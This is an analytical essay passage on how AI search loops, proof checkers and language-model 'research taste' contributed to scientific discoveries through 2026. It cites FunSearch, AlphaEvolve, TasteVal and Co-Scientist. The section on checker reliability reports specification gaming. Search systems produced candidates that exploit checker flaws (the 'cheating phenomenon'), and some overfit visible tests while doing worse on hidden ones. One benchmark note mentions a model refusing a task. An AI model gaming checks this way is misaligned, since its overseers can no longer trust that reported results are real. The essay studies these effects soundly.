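The models that made the discoveries of 2026 were trained with the same broad recipe as their predecessors, pretraining followed by RL, so a system trained to predict human text can produce an important original result. It is still plausible that pretraining leaves original ideas rare and that RL makes some of them common enough to find.

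Outsiders can't easily tell which changes within the recipe mattered most. The passage that Willison reproduced credits longer RL runs, but models also had more time to think, and larger or better pretrained models may have helped. In *Ring-Zero*, the trillion-parameter model reached 89% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached only 72% despite more RL steps.

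The reported computing times suggest that the winning ideas were no longer extremely rare by the time the models found them. OpenAI reported that its average October result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If the right approach had come up once in a million sessions, finding it would have taken millions of hours. OpenAI may have left failed attempts at the same problems out of its figure, but this conclusion would change only if it had left out a great many. Long reasoning could also explain the short times without much help from RL, since a model can try and reject hundreds of approaches within a session. That would fit Lee's view that the unit distance model succeeded through patience.

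The explanation also correctly predicts that mathematics would lead, since developers can reward a correct answer there automatically. Programming fits less well, because the survey of seven optimization problems found no clear acceleration. The prediction is hard to separate from the claim that models needed automatic checks while searching for answers, because the same checker can be used in both training and search.

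Kokotajlo's rule holds if "what the developers trained it to do" means solving hard problems that someone has posed, but not if it means making discoveries, because models learned largely from problems with known answers and then solved some that nobody had solved. That transfer is encouraging for other fields, but so far it extends only from posed problems to harder posed problems. Noticing that two diseases share a mechanism is a different task, and models get little practice at it when they are rewarded for answering set questions correctly.

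## Generating many candidates and checking them automatically

If a program can check answers, developers can also use it after training to pick the few good answers out of the many bad ones a model generates. They can then show the best candidates to the model, ask it to improve on them, and repeat this thousands of times. Some of the first discoveries credited to language models came from this kind of search.

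### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user writes an evaluator that scores candidate solutions, and usually also a skeleton program with one crucial function left for the model to improve.

The task in the cap set problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid without choosing three in a line. Each coordinate has three possible values, so the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The skeleton ranks the points by a priority score, goes down the list and adds every point that doesn't complete a line. The model writes only the function that computes the score. The first version of that function gave every point a score of zero.

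In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt. The model then writes a new version. The evaluator runs it, checks that the resulting set contains no line, and counts the points. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or break the rule, and keeps the rest for later prompts. It maintains several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the worst half of these populations with copies from the better ones, because a single population can easily get stuck refining one mediocre idea.

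The best earlier set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512, though only in 4 of 140 runs. Its output was a short program, so the researchers could also learn from reading it. In a related search, they noticed that the best program treated certain groups of three coordinates alike, and they restricted the next search to sets with that symmetry. The largest cap sets grow by some factor with each added dimension, and the restricted search raised the lower bound on that factor from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the bound is still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

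### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present in *AlphaEvolve*, extends the same idea to much longer programs. The user supplies an evaluator, a starting program and, optionally, background such as relevant papers. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with other programs that may suggest ideas.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's background material.
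3. A model proposes changes to particular blocks of the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The system stores the program and its scores in the database, which favors high scores but preserves some variety.

FunSearch improved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can improve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. It used two Gemini models, a fast one for most candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.

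For many of the mathematical problems, the evolved program was itself a search program. It had a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. Calling a language model is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a search program it writes can try millions of solutions with little computation.

The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Strassen's method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, so applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices. Used recursively, the new method takes about *n*^2.792 steps, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's. The improvement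 is small, and OpenAI has since claimed a much larger one in one of its October 2026 manuscripts.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 unit spheres to touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592.

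In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, but the user's expertise made a large difference. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions after they told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible. They concluded that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had the time to look, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

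Google has put some of AlphaEvolve's output to work in its own computing:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centers.
- A faster program for multiplying matrices, with an average speedup of 23%, cut the training time of Gemini by 1%.
- Another part of a large model, the attention calculation, ran 32% faster.
- A simpler chip circuit passed the designers' checks, although Google's standard design tools found the same simplification independently.

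These gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they come mostly from better engineering of existing systems. Google is the only source for the figures.

Other groups have since built open versions of this loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. EvoX (2026) changes its own search strategy during a run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of EvoX and three other systems and found a lot of waste. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one.

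### How reliable a checker has to be

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real discovery and the checker accepts 90% of the real ones. Out of a million candidates, 100 are real and 90 of these pass. If the checker also accepts 1% of the false ones, another 9,999 pass, so less than 1% of the accepted candidates are real. If it accepts only one false candidate in a million, about 99% of what it accepts is real.

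In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are real, *a* the share of real ones the checker accepts, and *f* the share of false ones it accepts, then

share of accepted candidates that are real = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False candidates the checker accepts | Real ones accepted, per million candidates | False ones accepted, per million candidates | Share of accepted candidates that are real |
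|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One in a million | 90 | 1 | 99% |

Generating more candidates doesn't improve these percentages, because real and false candidates increase in proportion. Rejecting real discoveries does much less harm than accepting false ones. If a checker accepted only 10% of the real discoveries, but still only one in a million false candidates, about 91% of what it accepted would be real, and the developer could make up for the lost discoveries by generating more candidates.

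This is a large part of why a model that could generate many candidates was of so little use in fields without formal checks. No program can read proposed disease mechanisms and reject all but one in a million of the false ones. An expert who wrongly approved only 1% of bad ideas would be very careful, and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is looser than that. In principle, three independent checks that each accept 1% of false candidates would together accept only one in a million. But a claim plausible enough to fool one expert will often fool the next for the same reason, and models from different companies may well share blind spots, given how similar their answers are.

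A better model also makes the checker's job easier. If one candidate in ten is real, and a checker accepts all the real ones and 1% of the false ones, over 90% of what it accepts is real. This helps explain how mathematicians could accept the unit distance proof based on expert reading. They had one promising argument to examine, whereas a weaker model might have given them thousands of bad ones. Fields without a formal checker could also benefit as models' ideas improve on average.

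The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the checker's error rate stays the same during the search. A search keeps whatever scores well, including candidates that exploit a mistake in the checker. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker tests it only at certain points, the search may produce a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. That candidate then goes into later prompts, which leads to more candidates that exploit the same mistake.

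Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem when they rescored programs on hidden tests from programming contests. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems, doing well on the visible tests at the expense of the hidden ones. On one problem, a system's visible score improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

### Whether this is just random search

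The blogger Sean Goedecke argued in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that systems like these were too close to random search to count as evidence that models have new ideas. Goedecke wrote that if someone connected a random number generator to a program that tests for primes, it wouldn't be fair to say the generator was smart enough to invent new primes.

Random search works for finding hundred-digit primes because about one in 230 numbers of that length is prime. If good programs for the cap set problem were anywhere near as common, the FunSearch team could have replaced the language model with random edits and done about as well.

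The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the team tried this. The task was to find a set of 3,003 elements that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. With its usual model, FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs, after generating about two million programs. With StarCoder, a slightly weaker model, it never found the full set, but it found sets large enough to improve on the previous record for cap set growth. With random edits, every run fell at least 240 elements short after more than 50 million programs, even though the researchers had tuned the edits to make FunSearch's best programs reachable.

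The model therefore contributed much more than random variation. But a set 240 elements short is still 92% of the full size, and the researchers admitted that random edits had worked better than they expected. The model also failed in all five runs when it had no skeleton, and again when it always received the original prompt instead of its best earlier programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought it made little use of the problem's context and was mainly a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". It seems fair to credit the 512-point set to the model and the search together.

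The quality of the model matters more in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues got worse results on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model. Georgiev and colleagues found that on a simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

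Still, some of the progress in these searches requires no ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard optimization method. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the full run's final result in 13 of 15 comparisons on mathematical tasks. A model first had to write a program worth adjusting, but much of what it did afterwards was tuning that ordinary software could do better. The runs they studied were short, so this may be less true of AlphaEvolve's results.

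Goedecke's objection is much weaker against the proofs of 2026. Evolutionary search depends on a score that rises as candidates improve, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that theorem proving didn't suit FunSearch because it was unclear how to provide such a score. If a checker only accepts or rejects a finished proof, the search can't select the random changes that bring a proof closer to correct. Even a proof of 100 symbols, with 50 possible symbols at each position, would be one of about 10^170 strings. The model therefore has to write a complete and correct argument before the checker accepts anything.

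This is also a reason not to attribute the discoveries of 2026 mainly to checkers. Lean and automatic evaluators already existed in 2023, when Patel first asked his question. Models later became much better at writing long arguments, and checkers made it possible to trust the results without waiting for experts to read them all.

### What a proof checker cannot settle

An evaluator can test a construction in only finitely many cases. When AlphaEvolve found a promising pattern for a version of the Kakeya problem on finite grids, Georgiev and colleagues had another Google system, Deep Think, write a proof that the pattern always works. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the three-dimensional proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

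Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement someone wrote, which may differ from the intended one. Suppose a formal version of the forced Navier–Stokes problem omitted the condition that the outside force must stay smooth. Someone could then pick a flow that breaks down, calculate the force that would produce it, and write a proof that Lean would accept, even though the result would be trivial.

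A mistake like this is worse than an occasional false acceptance because it affects every candidate, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that the model will exploit it. But people need to check the statement only once, and it is usually far shorter than the proof. For example, if a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to millions of lines, people could read the statement alone to know what it proved.

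Stating the problem can be much harder when nobody has written down a precise version of it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw early results.

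A checker also can't determine whether a result matters. AlphaEvolve lowered a bound in a problem of Erdős's from 0.380926 to 0.380924, which is correct and new but not very interesting. Later in 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether any of these systems had "told us something interesting that we didn't know already", and answered no, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. Models have since produced more interesting results, mostly by solving problems that mathematicians had already judged important.

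## Judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing

In 2026, models mostly relied on people to choose their problems, which fits the explanation that models lack research taste. But "taste" covers three skills that researchers can test separately: posing new questions, ranking ideas before anyone tries them, and predicting results.

A person or a model could easily be good at one of posing new questions, ranking ideas and predicting results, and bad at another. Swanson posed a new question when he asked whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. A doctor with money for one trial would have had to rank fish oil against other possible treatments. Someone good at predicting results might have expected fish oil to help only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

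### Ideas that nobody had tried

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, produced 49 ideas on the same topics. After a model rewrote all the ideas in one style, 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

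The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. They also scored the agent's ideas higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), though the feasibility gap could easily be chance. The overall scores were nearly equal.

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the researchers. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked their ideas in only the top 43% of all those they had worked on. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest, although only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct.

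The agent wasn't good at choosing among its own ideas. When one of the researchers running the study chose from the same ideas, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the agent's, and the researcher's choices had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's. Si and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the ideas that reviewers had scored in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But by a similar measure, the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so their scores weren't a reliable standard either.

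### What happened when experts carried the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the agent and 19 from the human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the work blind.

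| Average score out of 10 | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than the experts' did on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended up scoring higher, but the difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the agent's lead disappeared, but not that the experts had better ideas.

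Reviewers had often assumed that a proposed method would work. Once they could see the experiments, they noticed weak results and missing comparisons. Some of the agent's ideas had also called for expensive work. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the person who carried out the idea used automatic scoring instead. This happened with six of the agent's ideas, though excluding those six from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

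The agent was apparently better at writing proposals that sounded original than at finding methods that worked. But people are also poor at ranking untested ideas. The reviewers overrated the agent's proposals, and on most measures the scores before and after execution were only weakly related. The study covered only prompting methods, and its model was more than two years older than the best ones of late 2026.

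### Predicting which idea works better

The opposing view is that taste is mostly the ability to predict which ideas will succeed, and that people learn it by seeing many ideas succeed and fail. If so, a model should be able to learn it from far more examples than any person sees in a career.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods compared in the same AI paper. The model read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs and gave it summaries of related older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% before this training.

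The paper describes the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is a bit harsh. The researchers asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same method both times, so flipping a coin for each answer would score only 25%.

A model could also do well by guessing which method was newer, because papers usually report that their own new method won. Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that the trained model's accuracy didn't depend much on whether the newer method had won.

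They then gave 45 pairs from a difficult part of the test to 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. Choosing the best researcher on each topic after the answers were known raises the human score only to 27. The sample is small and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, but the results don't suggest that experts have a predictive instinct that models can't learn.

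Wen and colleagues also tested the trained model on 33 pairs using unpublished results from the follow-up by Si and colleagues, and it got 21 right. Guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

A judge with 77% accuracy would help less than that figure suggests. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 ideas are good, and the judge is right about 77% of the good ones and 77% of the bad ones. It would approve about 8 good ideas and 228 bad ones. A laboratory that tested ten of the approved ideas would find 0.33 good ones on average, compared with 0.1 if it picked from all 1,000 at random. The laboratory would find about three times as many good ideas, but nearly all of its experiments would still fail.

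*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards predict winners at least as well as leading models. This supports the view that models can learn prediction from the right data. The researchers haven't yet shown that such a model helps anyone choose better ideas in practice.

### Choosing experiments with and without a score

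*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose a good series of experiments on a fixed problem. Its eight tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining, came from AI development. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

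A model's "compute multiplier" was 2 if the best expert took 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a strong result, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best of at least two experts on each task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of only 0.03.

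Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. They suggest this may be a by-product of general improvement, since AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments. If so, models could still get much better at it. However, the models' final scores doubled only about every 15 months, so the models mostly learned to reach good solutions with less computing.

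Current models also seem to be getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the new scores. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. The models had closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score won't change and the estimated unavoidable error.

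The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could more easily mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

The tasks also gave models a quick and accurate score, which scientists often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. The experts always had the score, and their performance might also have fallen without it.

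In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models from autumn 2026 each read a recent NLP paper and proposed five small experiments of their own. They estimated how likely each experiment was to pass a threshold they had set, then ranked the five. Other models ran nearly all of the 415 proposed experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and judged their value.

The forecasts were informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it failed. The models scored 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for always giving the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well from the paper and the five short descriptions alone, so the reading and searching that went into a proposal gave the model no measurable advantage in predicting its outcome.

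The rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, the experiment a model ranked first was the one the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first was the judges' top choice about as often. Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

The judges were also models that favored obvious experiments, so the 38% may partly reflect a shared bias. No people took part, so it is unknown whether an NLP researcher would have ranked the experiments any better.

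### Posing new questions

Kanke's study also tested whether models come up with new questions. About 66% of the proposed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Kanke had asked each model to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched an experiment on these lists. For one paper, the four larger models began with the same experiment in all eight of their attempts.

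Most researchers who read a new paper probably think of obvious follow-ups too, so the models' obvious proposals may not show poor taste. The models also differed a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that the reviewing models thought were unobvious and went beyond checking the paper.

TasteVal is even less conclusive about originality. A model classified 540 solutions submitted by other models and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions had one either. The tasks rewarded a high score within 40 hours, and adapting known methods was probably the best way to get one.

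AI companies don't seem to trust models to choose what to study. Kanke cites a May 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. Companies could have many reasons for making that decision themselves, so this is weak evidence about what models can do.

### Training on what researchers valued

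To train models with better judgment, developers need examples of good and bad research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to distinguish the two. It trains a model to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers received more citations relative to comparable work. It then uses that model's predictions to reward a second model for proposing ideas with high predicted impact.

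Citations are plentiful and cover every field, so a reward based on them could work where no program can check an answer. But researchers cite papers for being fashionable or convenient as well as for being right. The reward would favor ideas that look like previous successes, and a second model trained on it might learn to write abstracts that the judge scores highly. Its proposals could then sound better than they are, as happened with the agent that Si and colleagues tested.

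Using ordinary models as judges may have the same effect. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus more on technical correctness and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) judges models' ideas by whether later papers pursue them. Each model reads a research community's work up to some date and proposes up to five ideas. Qwen2.5, an older and fairly small model, scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, which are presumably easier to match, so its lead may not be due to better judgment. A model that perfectly predicted what everyone would study next would also never propose an important question that everyone is neglecting.

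### Concepts whose value takes a century to show

Training models to invent useful concepts is harder still. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, Patel argued that developers can't easily train for anything they can't benchmark, and that it could take a hundred years to find out whether a concept is useful. Sanderson supported this with the history of group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry.

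Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the 18th century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied how rearranging the letters in an expression changes its value. For example, *ab* + *cd* can take only three different values however the four letters are rearranged, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. The same approach to the fifth degree would require an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and no such expression exists.

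Lagrange had found the right way to think about the problem, though he hadn't solved it. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries themselves. Reviewers rejected his papers, which were unclear and incomplete, and he died young. More than ten years passed before Joseph Liouville saw value in his notes, and about twenty years after that, Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory. Physicists didn't use group theory to predict quarks until the 20th century.

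A reward for solving the original problem would have gone to Abel. Galois would have received nothing for the work that eventually mattered more.

Liouville recognized the value of the ideas long before anyone applied them to particles, so the example, though good, doesn't show that there was no useful signal for a century. Developers could try to train models on the judgments of people like him, but if the training data includes the history of mathematics, it already shows which concepts succeeded. A model might then get the right answers from memory and learn nothing about judging new concepts.

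Sanderson suggested rewarding concepts that make explanations shorter. If a new definition takes 50 lines to set up and shortens each of 100 proofs from 40 lines to 10, it saves 2,950 lines in total, which a computer can measure immediately. This reward would have helped Galois less, because his theory had few existing proofs to shorten. But it could reward a model for finding the concept that makes a very long machine proof understandable to people.

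Sanderson was more optimistic about models finding unnoticed connections between fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had worked out a formula for how the zeros of Riemann's function are spaced, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognized it from the study of random matrices, which describe the energy levels of atomic nuclei. They found the connection because they happened to talk. A model that knows both subjects shouldn't need such luck, and Sanderson expected many more such connections over the next few years. He pointed to an Erdős problem that AI solved in 2026 with an idea from probability. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another.

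When a connection between distant parts of mathematics solves a known problem, its value is immediately clear, but many mathematicians look for connections before they know what they will use them for. Sanderson's example was the Langlands program, a long effort to map such connections. He thought this work would need more human involvement, because someone has to decide whether a connection is the kind they were hoping to find.

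Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described taste as more personal when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He said he is guided by a sense of how AI ought to work, which he gets from thinking about people and looking for simple and beautiful ideas. That sense helps him persist when an experiment contradicts it, since the experiment may have a bug. He recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and took hours to choose a pair of socks. Sutskever wondered whether machine learning lacks something like the emotions that tell people how well they are doing before they see the final result.

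Galois had this kind of conviction, but so do many researchers whose ideas turn out to be wrong, and we hear much less about them. Patel mentioned to Sanderson that Einstein's conviction that things should look the same in different reference frames helped lead him to relativity. Sanderson replied that Einstein was also convinced that God does not play dice, and that if all scientists had been like Einstein, progress on quantum mechanics might have halted. Science benefits from researchers who disagree about what is promising, so training every model on the same idea of good taste could do harm even if that idea is usually right.

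### Which skills are weak

Language models are no longer obviously weak at predicting results, at least in AI research. GPT-4.1 predicted them poorly in 2025 until Wen and colleagues trained it on past outcomes, but leading models from autumn 2026 make informative forecasts without special training. Other sciences have fewer cheap experiments to learn from. In the drug-target test by Siu and colleagues, the models did about as well as a ranking based on what companies had already tried.

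Models from 2024 ranked untried ideas badly, but experts weren't much better. By autumn 2026 the best model could choose experiments at least as efficiently as experts when it received a quick and accurate score. There is still no good evidence that models can pick the best of their own ideas without such a score.

Even models from October 2026 still seem weakest at posing new questions and inventing concepts. However, people have mostly given models existing problems, including the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model, so there is little evidence of what models would find if developers trained them to choose their own.

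Mathematicians had already posed thousands of open problems, so a lack of good questions can't explain why models discovered so little before 2025. It also doesn't explain why biology fell behind mathematics. Doctors already know they want a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, but they don't know which of the many plausible treatments would work.

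## Testing ideas against the world

If several candidate treatments for Alzheimer's disease fit all the published research, doctors can't learn from reading which one works. Someone has to test them on cells, animals and eventually patients. This may explain why models discovered so little outside mathematics. They could read and write but couldn't run experiments, so they could produce only conjectures.

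Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, makes the argument precise. For two hypotheses A and B and the published evidence E,

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The left side is how many times more likely A is than B given the evidence. If both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reader may still prefer A because similar ideas have worked before, but rereading the same papers won't help them decide between A and B.

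Suppose that 30 drugs might treat a disease and exactly one of them works. A laboratory that tests them one at a time in random order will need 15.5 tests on average to find it. If a model first ranks the drugs, with an 80% chance of putting the right one in its top five, the average falls to 6 tests, because the laboratory needs about 3 when the right drug is in the top five and about 18 when it isn't. Even a perfect ranking leaves one test to do, since nobody knows yet that the ranking is perfect. And if none of the 30 drugs works, the laboratory has to test all of them to find that out, whatever order the model puts them in.

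If each test takes a month, the model has saved more than nine months, but making it think ten times faster would save almost no more time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same imbalance. Agents have made hypotheses easy to produce in large numbers, while testing them remains slow and expensive, and even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow. The essay treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions to this pattern.

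### A hypothesis that a laboratory had already confirmed

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, is a scaffold in which several agents built on Gemini propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Its best-known test concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Viruses that infect bacteria normally use a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject their DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but needs a virus's tail. Each of these viruses infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same kind of cf-PICI turns up in many species.

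José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London spent years working out how. They found that the shells can attach to tails from many different viruses. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first matched their answer. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

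Accounts differ on how much of the answer was already in print. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), which Google's team published in Nature, describes the background information as minimal. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist received the research question, the introduction to the Imperial team's paper and its list of references. But Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that Co-Scientist also received a 2023 paper in which the same team had described how cf-PICIs steal tails. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells.

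The remaining step was therefore fairly small, and Co-Scientist may have taken it by missing the restriction that had misled the experts. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. This makes the hypothesis less original than it first sounded, but connecting published findings is close to what Patel had asked for.

The team gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of them suggested that the shells interact with tails, according to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on a microbiology blog. Co-Scientist worked for days and the others for minutes, so much of the difference may be due to the extra computing.

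Co-Scientist's answer alone didn't show that its first hypothesis was correct. Penadés thought the other four made sense too, and his team has started working on one that it had never considered. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that validating a new hypothesis can take decades, so they used a question that their experiments had already answered. That was a sensible test, but it covered only one question. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists couldn't readily replicate it without Google.

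Co-Scientist's work on liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, did involve new experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that might treat the condition. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did.

Peltz's choices had more published evidence behind them, so someone who chose drugs by the amount of published evidence would have chosen the wrong ones. The result is only weak evidence that Co-Scientist has better judgment than Peltz, because if two of five drugs work, both will be among any given three 30% of the time by chance. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said there was "nothing new here" because all of Co-Scientist's drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

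### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, built by the San Francisco research organization FutureHouse, that went through two rounds of proposals and experiments. Its starting input was the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten ways the disease might arise and picked one to work on. Its plan was to help certain cells behind the retina engulf more of the worn-out material from the light-sensing cells.

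Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, listed 30 existing drug candidates and ranked them. People tested the top five on cells in a dish. They used fluorescent beads instead of the eye material Robin had suggested, because beads were available. One candidate, Y-27632, made the cells engulf more beads. This was partly a rediscovery, because one of the papers in Robin's search had already reported that Y-27632 helps such cells from human donors.

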